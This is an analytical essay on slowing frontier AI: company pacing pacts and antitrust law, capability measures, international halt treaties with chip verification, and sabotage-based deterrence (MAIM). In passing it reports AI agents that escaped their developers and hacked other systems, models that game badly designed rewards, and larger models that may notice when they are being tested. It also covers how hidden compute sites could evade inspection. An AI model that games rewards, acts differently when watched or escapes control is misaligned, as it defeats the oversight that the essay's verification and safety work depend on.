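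The suit may fail, because public support for an essay is weak evidence of a binding deal. But a pact firm enough to slow any company down would give future plaintiffs a much stronger case. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat such a pact as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Existing exceptions, such as the one for joint research, offer only partial protection.

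Amodei expected this problem and wrote in the September essay that the government need not take part in talks between companies but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting. Both may be right, because they seem to have different measures in mind. A company can admit evaluators or delay its own model without anyone's permission, but an agreement between companies to limit speed is legally much riskier.

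Instead of a formal exemption, regulators could issue guidance on what the government does not intend to prosecute. This could make it safer for companies to share test methods or accident reports. But subscribers could still sue, so guidance probably could not support a real limit on speed.

There is good reason to be wary of an exemption. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would favour Anthropic and other established companies, since new ones could not afford to comply with the rules. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would spare most start-ups, but it would still shield the leading companies from competition with one another. An exemption would be easier to defend if it covered only limits tied to a specific danger, expired after a fixed time, and left companies free to compete on price.

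### What would the companies measure?

A pact to slow down needs an agreed measurement or event that triggers a stop. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. Each developer would adopt "common limits" and cross one only after its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Because each developer would adopt the limits individually, the plan might carry less antitrust risk than a signed pact, but any of them could drop out.

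In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures and several objections. The main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reports the figures for four OpenAI models, using an index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
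|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Developers could also manipulate the measure once limits depended on it. If they could not improve pretraining, they might rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score by any means. Anthropic's larger pretrained models have scored lower on its tests for misaligned behaviour, so a limit on pretraining might hold back some safety improvements. However, larger models may also be better at noticing when they are being tested, which makes those scores hard to interpret.

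Training compute is a weak measure for a similar reason. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by two-thirds a year, as in the example about state laws, then after two years developers could stay within a fixed cap and build a model that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start.

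Limiting compute could still be useful to a pact. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones, so a cap on compute could also limit the benefit of better algorithms. Researchers also need compute for experiments. Anthropic's evidence is therefore a stronger argument against a cap on single training runs than against the rule in Gan's model, which restricts all research compute.

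Kaplan would combine several measures: capability scores after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside each company, and the company would wait before using a new model to build its successor. But *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing scale shows how much better one model is than another. A rise from 130 to 140 may be a larger or smaller improvement than one from 140 to 150. A fixed ceiling could still work if the scores put models in the right order, but a limit on how many points scores may rise each year could not.

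A waiting period avoids the problem of scale, since anyone inside the company can check how many days have passed. Evaluators would still have to judge whether a project during that period was safety research or relabelled capability research.

They would also have to be able to tell rivals what they found. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but a competitor deciding whether to delay its own model for months may want to see more.

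### What the case for company pacts assumes

A pact must have few enough members for each to watch the others. This holds fairly well in the United States, where four or five developers lead the field. But all of them would have to join, and Google's autumn releases and Musk's remark about research suggest that agreeing with an essay does not mean a developer will slow down.

The members must also share a measure they cannot easily manipulate. They don't have one yet, although OpenAI and Anthropic recently published loss figures they had long kept secret, within two weeks of each other. A mandatory waiting period looks more practical for now than a limit on capability.

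AI companies can legally make separate promises, but it is doubtful that they can legally agree on a joint limit to how fast they develop AI. Congress could remove the doubt by imposing the limit itself, as Amodei now wants, though it would then no longer be an agreement among the companies.

Finally, a pact can work only if no outsider is close behind. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" to work on safety, but he puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) explains that Amodei would slow down only as far as the lead allows, and would protect that lead with export controls on chips and action against copying. Copying is already common. Anthropic says that people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used 151 million exchanges with Claude to try to reproduce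 its abilities. A pact among American companies could, for some months, reduce the risk that they lose control of their own models. It would not restrain a government that wants AI for war or repression, and a two-year delay would require Chinese developers to slow down as well.

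## Can countries agree to limit AI and check that others comply?

A pact among American companies could delay AI development by only some months, so a longer delay would need an agreement between governments. The United States and China don't trust each other, so they would need verification, or ways to check that the other side keeps its promises. Proposals range from banning a few dangerous uses of AI to stopping all work on more capable general models.

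### Red lines and common rules

The mildest proposals set red lines, which are things no country or company may do with AI. Campaigners launched a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN in September 2025 and asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. A year later, the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement.

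Red lines on how countries use AI are fairly easy to accept but can be hard to check. Suppose two countries promise that a human will make every major military decision. Neither can see whether the other's officers think about a machine's advice or simply approve it. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, worries that without clearly defined limits, commanders could come to rely on machines under the pressure of war.

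A stricter agreement would set common safety rules without limiting how capable AI may become. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest compulsory safety tests and monitoring for dangerous abilities. If developers were worse off breaking the rules than following them, careful developers would no longer lose out to careless ones. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, thinks a binding treaty on the pace of AI is unlikely for now, and proposes an international standards body modelled on the boards that govern global finance.

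Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, object that nobody, including any standards body, knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Developers could follow every rule and still lose control of a model. The objection is weaker for misuse, because governments already know some useful rules, such as protecting models from theft.

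Dario Amodei's proposal is even stricter. According to Il Giornale's *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia*, he wants a deal with China that sets a "speed limit" on AI self-improvement, modelled on the SALT agreements that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles in the 1970s.

### A halt, and the means to impose one

Barnett and Scher want the world to be able to stop frontier AI. They call a global moratorium on developing and deploying it a Halt, and everything governments would need to impose one an Off Switch. That includes knowing where AI chips are, having the legal power to shut projects down, and deciding in advance who gives the order. Governments could build the Off Switch without agreeing to use it, so people who worry only about terrorism might support it too.

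A Halt could have three stages:

1. Governments deal with any emergency, such as an AI system that has escaped from its developer and is trying to gain power.
2. A short pause of months to years buys time to negotiate. The United States could pause alone if it had a large lead, but otherwise China would have to stop as well.
3. A moratorium lasts for years or decades, until researchers have good reason to think that development can safely resume.

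Scher and colleagues, who also work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but other countries did not, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. They therefore want a coalition led by the United States and China that nearly every other country would join. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

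The institute's 2025 draft has these main rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Nobody may do research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.
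- People may keep using existing models, and developers may build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The training limit is one hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. It would prohibit a developer from repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists two rival proposals that would allow a thousand times as much computing power for training as the draft. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods produce more capable models from the same computing power.

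They admit that a limit on training works only if it starts before anyone has built a dangerous model. After that, governments would also have to control how people run the model. They would need the same control over AI that can do much of the work of AI research. Leading companies now use AI for a growing share of their research, so the draft may already be too narrow.

In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, another group of researchers proposes that factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run approved ones. Countries would gradually retire the old chips. The researchers think this could pause frontier development for a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The plan would need fewer inspectors in the long run, but someone would have to monitor the old chips until they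 were gone.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who think a halt is impossible often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with the payoffs below, where each cell lists country A's result first and country B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
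| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races in either case, and so does B, although each would get 3 instead of 2 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the AI race is a stag hunt. In this game, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

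| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A still races if B does, but prefers to hold back if B holds back. The value of both countries racing falls from 2 in the first table to 1, because a race raises the risk of catastrophe and nuclear war. The value of racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because the country behind could steal the leader's models or attack its data centres before the lead became decisive. The value of both holding back rises from 3 to 5, because cooperation can reduce the dangers without raising the risk of war.

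In a stag hunt, countries mainly need reassurance that the others will hold back. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will too. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing even if it is sure that B will hold back, so an agreement needs a penalty. A guaranteed penalty of more than 1 for racing alone would turn the prisoner's dilemma in the first table into a stag hunt.

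The numbers are illustrations, and only their order matters. A simple test is whether a country would want to build superintelligence if its rival were certain not to. Let W be the value of winning, D the cost of a catastrophe and p the chance that building it causes one. Racing alone beats a joint halt only if

(1 − p)W − pD > 0, or p < W/(W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a government gains from cheating while others comply only if the risk of catastrophe is below 10 percent. A government that puts the risk at 20 percent is therefore in a stag hunt, where it prefers to comply as long as others do. One that puts it at 1 percent is in a prisoner's dilemma, where it prefers to cheat whatever others do. President Trump, who recently called the technology "almost completely good", probably belongs in the second group. For such a government, persuasion about the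 risk and penalties for cheating can each partly replace the other.

### When does cheating pay?

Suppose a country that secretly breaks an agreement gains 10 if nobody notices and loses 40 if somebody does. If d is the chance of detection, cheating is worth

(1 − d) × 10 − d × 40 = 10 − 50d

The expected gain from cheating is positive only when d, the chance of detection, is below 10/(10 + 40), or 20 percent. Inspectors who would miss most violations could still deter this country. But if it valued superintelligence at 100, deterring it would require a chance of detection above 100/140, or 71 percent.

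Detection must also come before the cheat succeeds. Say inspectors have a 5 percent chance each month of discovering a secret project. If the project takes a year, they have a

1 − 0.95^12 = 46 percent

chance of finding it in time, which is enough to deter a country that would gain 10. If it takes four months, the chance is only 19 percent and cheating pays. Finding the project later might not help, because a country that already controlled superintelligence could be too powerful to punish. As AI speeds up AI research, inspectors will have less time.

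### What inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of verifying limits on computing power into three tasks: watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They examine only whether each is technically possible and leave out legal and commercial obstacles.

They think inspectors could monitor known chips well enough by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning the work that a developer says it did. If doubts remained, the inspectors could cut the power. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the specialised memory. The most advanced machines for printing chips, which each fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes, come only from the Dutch company ASML.

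Hidden chips are the hardest part of checking compliance. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Large data centres can be recognised from space, mainly by their cooling equipment, but small ones look like ordinary buildings.

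| Size in H100 chips | Power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public study, whose software recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that disguised a site might hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

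A site can be too small for satellites to find reliably but still large enough to complete a forbidden run of 10^24 operations. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 1,000 of them could finish the run in about a month, while 16 would need about five years. The draft treaty's 16-chip limit therefore makes sense, but satellites could not enforce it, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and surprise visits to find most small sites.

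Better algorithms would widen the gap. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier examples and in an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a project that needs 240,000 chips today would need about 1,000 after five years. By the same estimate, the transformer design behind today's language models delivered around two years of this progress at once, and another such discovery could come with little warning. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as chips, though they dislike doing so. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant work, so governments could interview them and protect informants. But a researcher can work out a better algorithm without using any chips, and satellites could not detect that work.

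### Verification research in 2025 and 2026

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. Each country would suspect the other's chips of containing a secret back door, so the method does not require a chip that both trust. Inspectors would still have to work out from the records whether anyone broke the rules.

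*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the electric current chips draw matches the work a developer has declared. It cites recordings in which training is hidden among the ordinary work of serving users. This is a realistic test, because a cheating country would probably train in an approved data centre if it could.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software can tell training from other work when the cloud company cooperates. The software becomes less accurate when developers spread training across several providers, and nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. These methods are promising, but nobody has shown they would work against a hostile government.

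Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on nuclear missiles were. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same on the outside. Experts on both sides could check the readings. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI model is dangerous. Limits on chips and power are easier to verify than rules on a model's behaviour, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity.

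### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

Governments are talking about AI more than they were a year ago, but no US–China talks have produced a limit on its capabilities. In September, world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said practical solutions were needed.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington the same week. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents but made no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, for example, Washington would need a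 quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks what counts as an "incident" and who would answer at each end.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced this in a television interview, but VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. Bessent had also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be a step towards common rules, though he said the countries would keep competing. Two days before the summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced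 chips.

Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Il Giornale reports that he had already rejected Amodei's plan to slow down but was open to common guardrails with China after the summit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

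Wider talks have gone no further. The 2024 AI summit in Seoul produced voluntary promises from companies. At another summit, in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to create a framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks by the following year, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* in The Brussels Times.

Rival countries have some common interest in limiting AI. Trager notes that the Chinese company Tencent, like several American developers, has found its own AI agents hacking. A government that fears losing control of its own AI has a reason to slow down regardless of what its rival does.

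### Cheating, delay and abuse of power

Critics expect a rival to sign an agreement and then break it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that verification and penalties exist because countries don't trust each other, and that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War. They also argue that if one country races, its rival may race too. In 2025 they did not think an all-out race had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier AI and many leading models were open to anyone. Their assessment is less reassuring now, since Trager writes that the United States and China seem to believe they must outpace each other to dominate the world.

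Past agreements have a mixed record. Barnett and Scher cite the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Biological Weapons Convention. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years. Barnett and Scher accept that earlier bans often covered technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is already very useful.

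A halt would also delay new medicines and economic growth, and perhaps safety research, since researchers learn from more capable models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Tests for dangerous abilities also do little good if nobody can stop when a model fails them. This is a good argument for slowing down, but a weaker one for a halt of several decades, because researchers might then wait a very long time for a more capable model to study.

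Scher and colleagues accept the cost because they think superintelligence built with current methods could cause human extinction. They start from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the book argues for this danger much more fully than it argues that a treaty is the best remedy, or that governments need one now. Someone could accept the danger and still prefer a slower, closely inspected development programme.

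The power to enforce a halt could be abused. Governments would know where every large group of AI chips was and which researchers could build advanced models, and an authoritarian government could use the same system to watch its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and shared international control as safeguards. Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its owners can control it. If it is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before the danger. Shared control would also begin with a council of just the United States and China, and neither would have much reason to object to how the other treats its own citizens.

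### What the case for international agreements assumes

To agree to limits, leaders must believe that AI is dangerous enough to justify giving something up. The American and Chinese governments now accept that some AI incidents could threaten them both, which is enough to support a hotline but not a halt to AI development. The US government also openly opposes global regulation. A serious accident or clearer evidence that developers are losing control of their models could quickly change both governments' positions.

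For an agreement to limit AI to work, each side must be able to detect the other's violations in time to respond. This is realistic for new chips and very large data centres, but doubtful for hidden sites with a few thousand chips, and nobody has a reliable way to check algorithmic research. Verification will become harder each year unless progress in algorithms slows.

To be deterred from cheating, a country must also expect to lose more if caught than it hopes to gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for enforcement and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Sanctions may not deter a government that expects superintelligence to make it dominant. Scher and colleagues would allow countries to disrupt a forbidden project if sanctions failed, which is close to the threats of sabotage other strategists propose.

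If these conditions held, an agreement could reduce more of the main dangers than any strategy discussed so far. It could slow the spread of models that help terrorists, give researchers time to work on controlling AI, and remove one reason for a great power to attack another. It would do less to stop governments from using existing AI to repress their own people.

The first SALT talks took two and a half years, and AI could change a great deal during negotiations that long. But governments could start tracking chips before they agree on any limit. Each year they wait, there are more untracked chips that inspectors would later have to find.

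## Would the threat of sabotage keep rivals from racing to superintelligence?

Scher and colleagues would let countries disrupt a forbidden AI project if sanctions failed, but only under a treaty. A government that expected a rival to dominate it might not wait for a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states will threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance, and that governments should shape these threats into stable deterrence. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

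Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt ran Google for ten years, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed that makes the same case, predicts that MAIM will become "the default regime" once governments recognise the stakes.

### Why a bid for dominance would invite sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument while answering its critics. It has four steps:

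1. Superintelligence would make its sole owner dominant. A state with superhuman AI scientists could invent weapons faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces.
2. Rivals will not accept this. Russia, for example, would not rely on an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. A state that lost control of its own system would also endanger everyone else.
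3. Rivals can interfere. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centres that are hard to hide or bury, and security at most AI companies is lax.
4. A state that bids for dominance should therefore expect sabotage, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to bid.

The first step depends on how far one country gets ahead, because two countries with equally good superintelligence could not easily dominate each other. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a small lead to become a large one through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are less sure, because China has stayed close behind the United States and could steal American models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks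 countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. But the paper adds that unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the argument, with the United States in the lead. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence. If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Together these give

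0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 25 percent

These are one analyst's guesses, and raising each by ten percentage points would lift the result to 39 percent. But they show that someone can think each step is more likely than not and still expect the whole strategy to fail.

### Escalation in steps

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that begins with spying and covert interference, rises through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on AI facilities, and ends with hostilities that extend beyond AI. A state would start low on the ladder so that its rival could stop or negotiate before the conflict grew.

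They also want governments to tell each other which projects they would consider intolerable. Countries would avoid fortifying data centres and would build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Over time, agreed inspections would replace some spying.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and Khoja call the nuclear comparison a teaching aid and say that MAIM depends on the particular features of AI. MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in several ways.

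| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | To retaliate after an attack | To stop a project before it succeeds |
| The trigger | A nuclear launch | A judgement that a rival's project has become dangerous |
| Knowing who attacked | Essential, because the victim must know whom to hit back | Not essential, because a project can fail whoever sabotaged it |
| What makes the threat work | Weapons that survive a first strike | AI projects that rivals can see and disrupt |
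| The aim | To prevent nuclear war indefinitely | To hold off superintelligence for some years, until countries can verify limits on it |

Under MAD, each side could absorb an attack and still destroy the other, so neither gained by striking first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the source of the "suicide region" model, expresses this as a formula. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

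(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is now the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the strike. If the strike costs $100 billion, has a 10 percent chance of success and would otherwise bring $10 trillion of damage, the prize must exceed $91 trillion. Doubling the damage raises the figure to $181 trillion. If the enemy's weapons are certain to survive, no prize is large enough.

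In the AI race, by contrast, the size of the possible disaster made no difference, because waiting gave no protection against a rival's unsafe system. MAIM is meant to give a waiting state some protection by letting it stop the rival. But the state has to act before the rival builds superintelligence, because afterwards it may have no way to retaliate.

This makes MAIM less stable than MAD. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the AI race to chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each side can raise the risk of a disaster neither wants,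 and an accident can then cause it.

A data centre is also a different kind of target from a missile silo. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology. The same chips might run a weapons project and later a hospital's records, so attacking them could look like an attack on the whole economy.

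### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack crosses a clear line, others can see it coming, and they know who launched it. The victim's weapons survive and will probably reach their targets. Nuclear weapons don't escape their owners' control, and both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM clearly lacks four of these features (the clear line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and may lack the other three.

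Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges a strategy of prevention by the standards of retaliation. They are right about attribution, because sabotage can set a developer back six months even if nobody knows who did it. But an anonymous attack is a poor warning, because the victim may not know whose limit it has crossed or what would satisfy the attacker. A government could also plausibly mistake an accident for sabotage, for example if AI agents escaped and hacked another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

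Wildeford and Delaney's stronger objection is that the victim of sabotage might retaliate. In 2018 the US government said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war. They add that ideas of acceptable behaviour change, and that mutual assured destruction, for example, would have sounded absurd in 1930.

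This explains why a state might feel entitled to sabotage a rival, but not why it would expect to avoid retaliation. States already spy on each other and break into each other's computers, so the lower steps of the ladder are believable, but the higher steps are much less so. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Governments would therefore most readily carry out the kinds of sabotage least likely to stop a determined rival.

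### Can rivals see enough?

A state that threatens to stop dangerous projects has to recognise one. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that it could:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025.
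- A breakthrough might come faster than spies can report and interpret it.
- Many companies at many sites do the work, which leaves a great deal to watch.
- The spying needed to follow a rival's progress can also be used to steal its methods, so it creates hostility of its own.

An error in either direction could be disastrous. If the United States mistook a large Chinese cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence, it might start a needless conflict. If it missed a real bid, it could lose its chance to respond.

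False alarms would probably be common, because real bids are rare. Say there is a 5 percent chance in any year that a rival is making one. Intelligence agencies would notice 90 percent of real bids, but would also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. The chance that a given alarm is real is then

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32 percent

About two alarms in three would be false, even with agencies this good.

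Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for talks and inspections would reduce the problem. They are right about the danger, but a false alarm does more harm when governments have prepared and promised to act on alarms. David Abecassis raises a difficulty with the second claim in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state needs something like inspections before it can make a precise threat. It could instead threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would look like blackmail.

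Arnold's objection therefore still holds, but it applies to the crude version of MAIM. Countries that had already agreed on inspections would have far fewer false alarms.

### Is stopping any better than being sabotaged?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat would deter anyone. They argue that a state that gives in loses its AI programme, just as it would in a successful attack, but racing on gives it a chance of winning first.

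The objection is strongest when sabotage makes the victim lose only the project. In the table, a state values superintelligence at 100, as in the earlier example about cheating on a treaty. The table shows how likely successful sabotage must be before racing stops being worthwhile, as other losses are added one by one.

| Costs of racing | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|
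| None, apart from the lost prize | 100 percent |
| The state also spends 10 on the project | 90 percent |
| Successful sabotage also does 40 of other damage | 64 percent |
| By racing, the state also gives up a rival's restraint worth 20 | 50 percent |

The last row matters most for the dispute. A state gains little by stopping while its rival carries on, but it becomes safer if its rival stops in exchange. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack American projects would probably also accept limits on its own projects.

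Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even if a rival races on, threats can push it towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research. If it ignores every warning, they add, other states will at least know its intentions. This is a reasonable case for using threats to slow a rival down, but it is weaker than the original claim that threats would stop states from trying. They do not think a state would race regardless of the consequences, but the RAND argument requires only that a state think it has a fair chance of winning.

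RAND's objection is decisive against relying on a threat of sabotage alone, but much weaker against combining that threat with a promise of mutual restraint. Such a promise would need a kind of verification that countries have not yet negotiated.

### Too fast or too gradual

Abecassis sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern red lines. The dangerous act must be impossible without crossing the line, the other side must be able to monitor the line, and both sides must know where it is. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest fully automated AI research as a red line. Abecassis thinks this line comes too late, because an intelligence recursion might finish before anyone could identify it and respond. Fully automated research also has no clear beginning, so a country could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack.

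Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

The timing argument is plausible but depends on when the rival notices the takeoff. Gan's 18-month takeoff might leave enough time to respond if spies detected it at the start. If they needed a year to be sure, only six months would remain, and Gan puts three-quarters of the danger in the last three months. The power grid example is less convincing because a blackout is sudden and visible to everyone, whereas automation can spread through a company one task at a time.

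Google DeepMind's statements in autumn 2026 show how hard it would be to tell when a company had crossed the line. In October the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, the company's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

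Both statements may be true, because AI can help to build its successors without doing all the work. But a Chinese analyst who read only the October report would see little cause for alarm, while one who read only the interview might think that recursive self-improvement had begun. Abecassis has the better argument on red lines, because the 88 percent figure could fall to 60 and then to 20 without sabotage becoming justified on any particular day.

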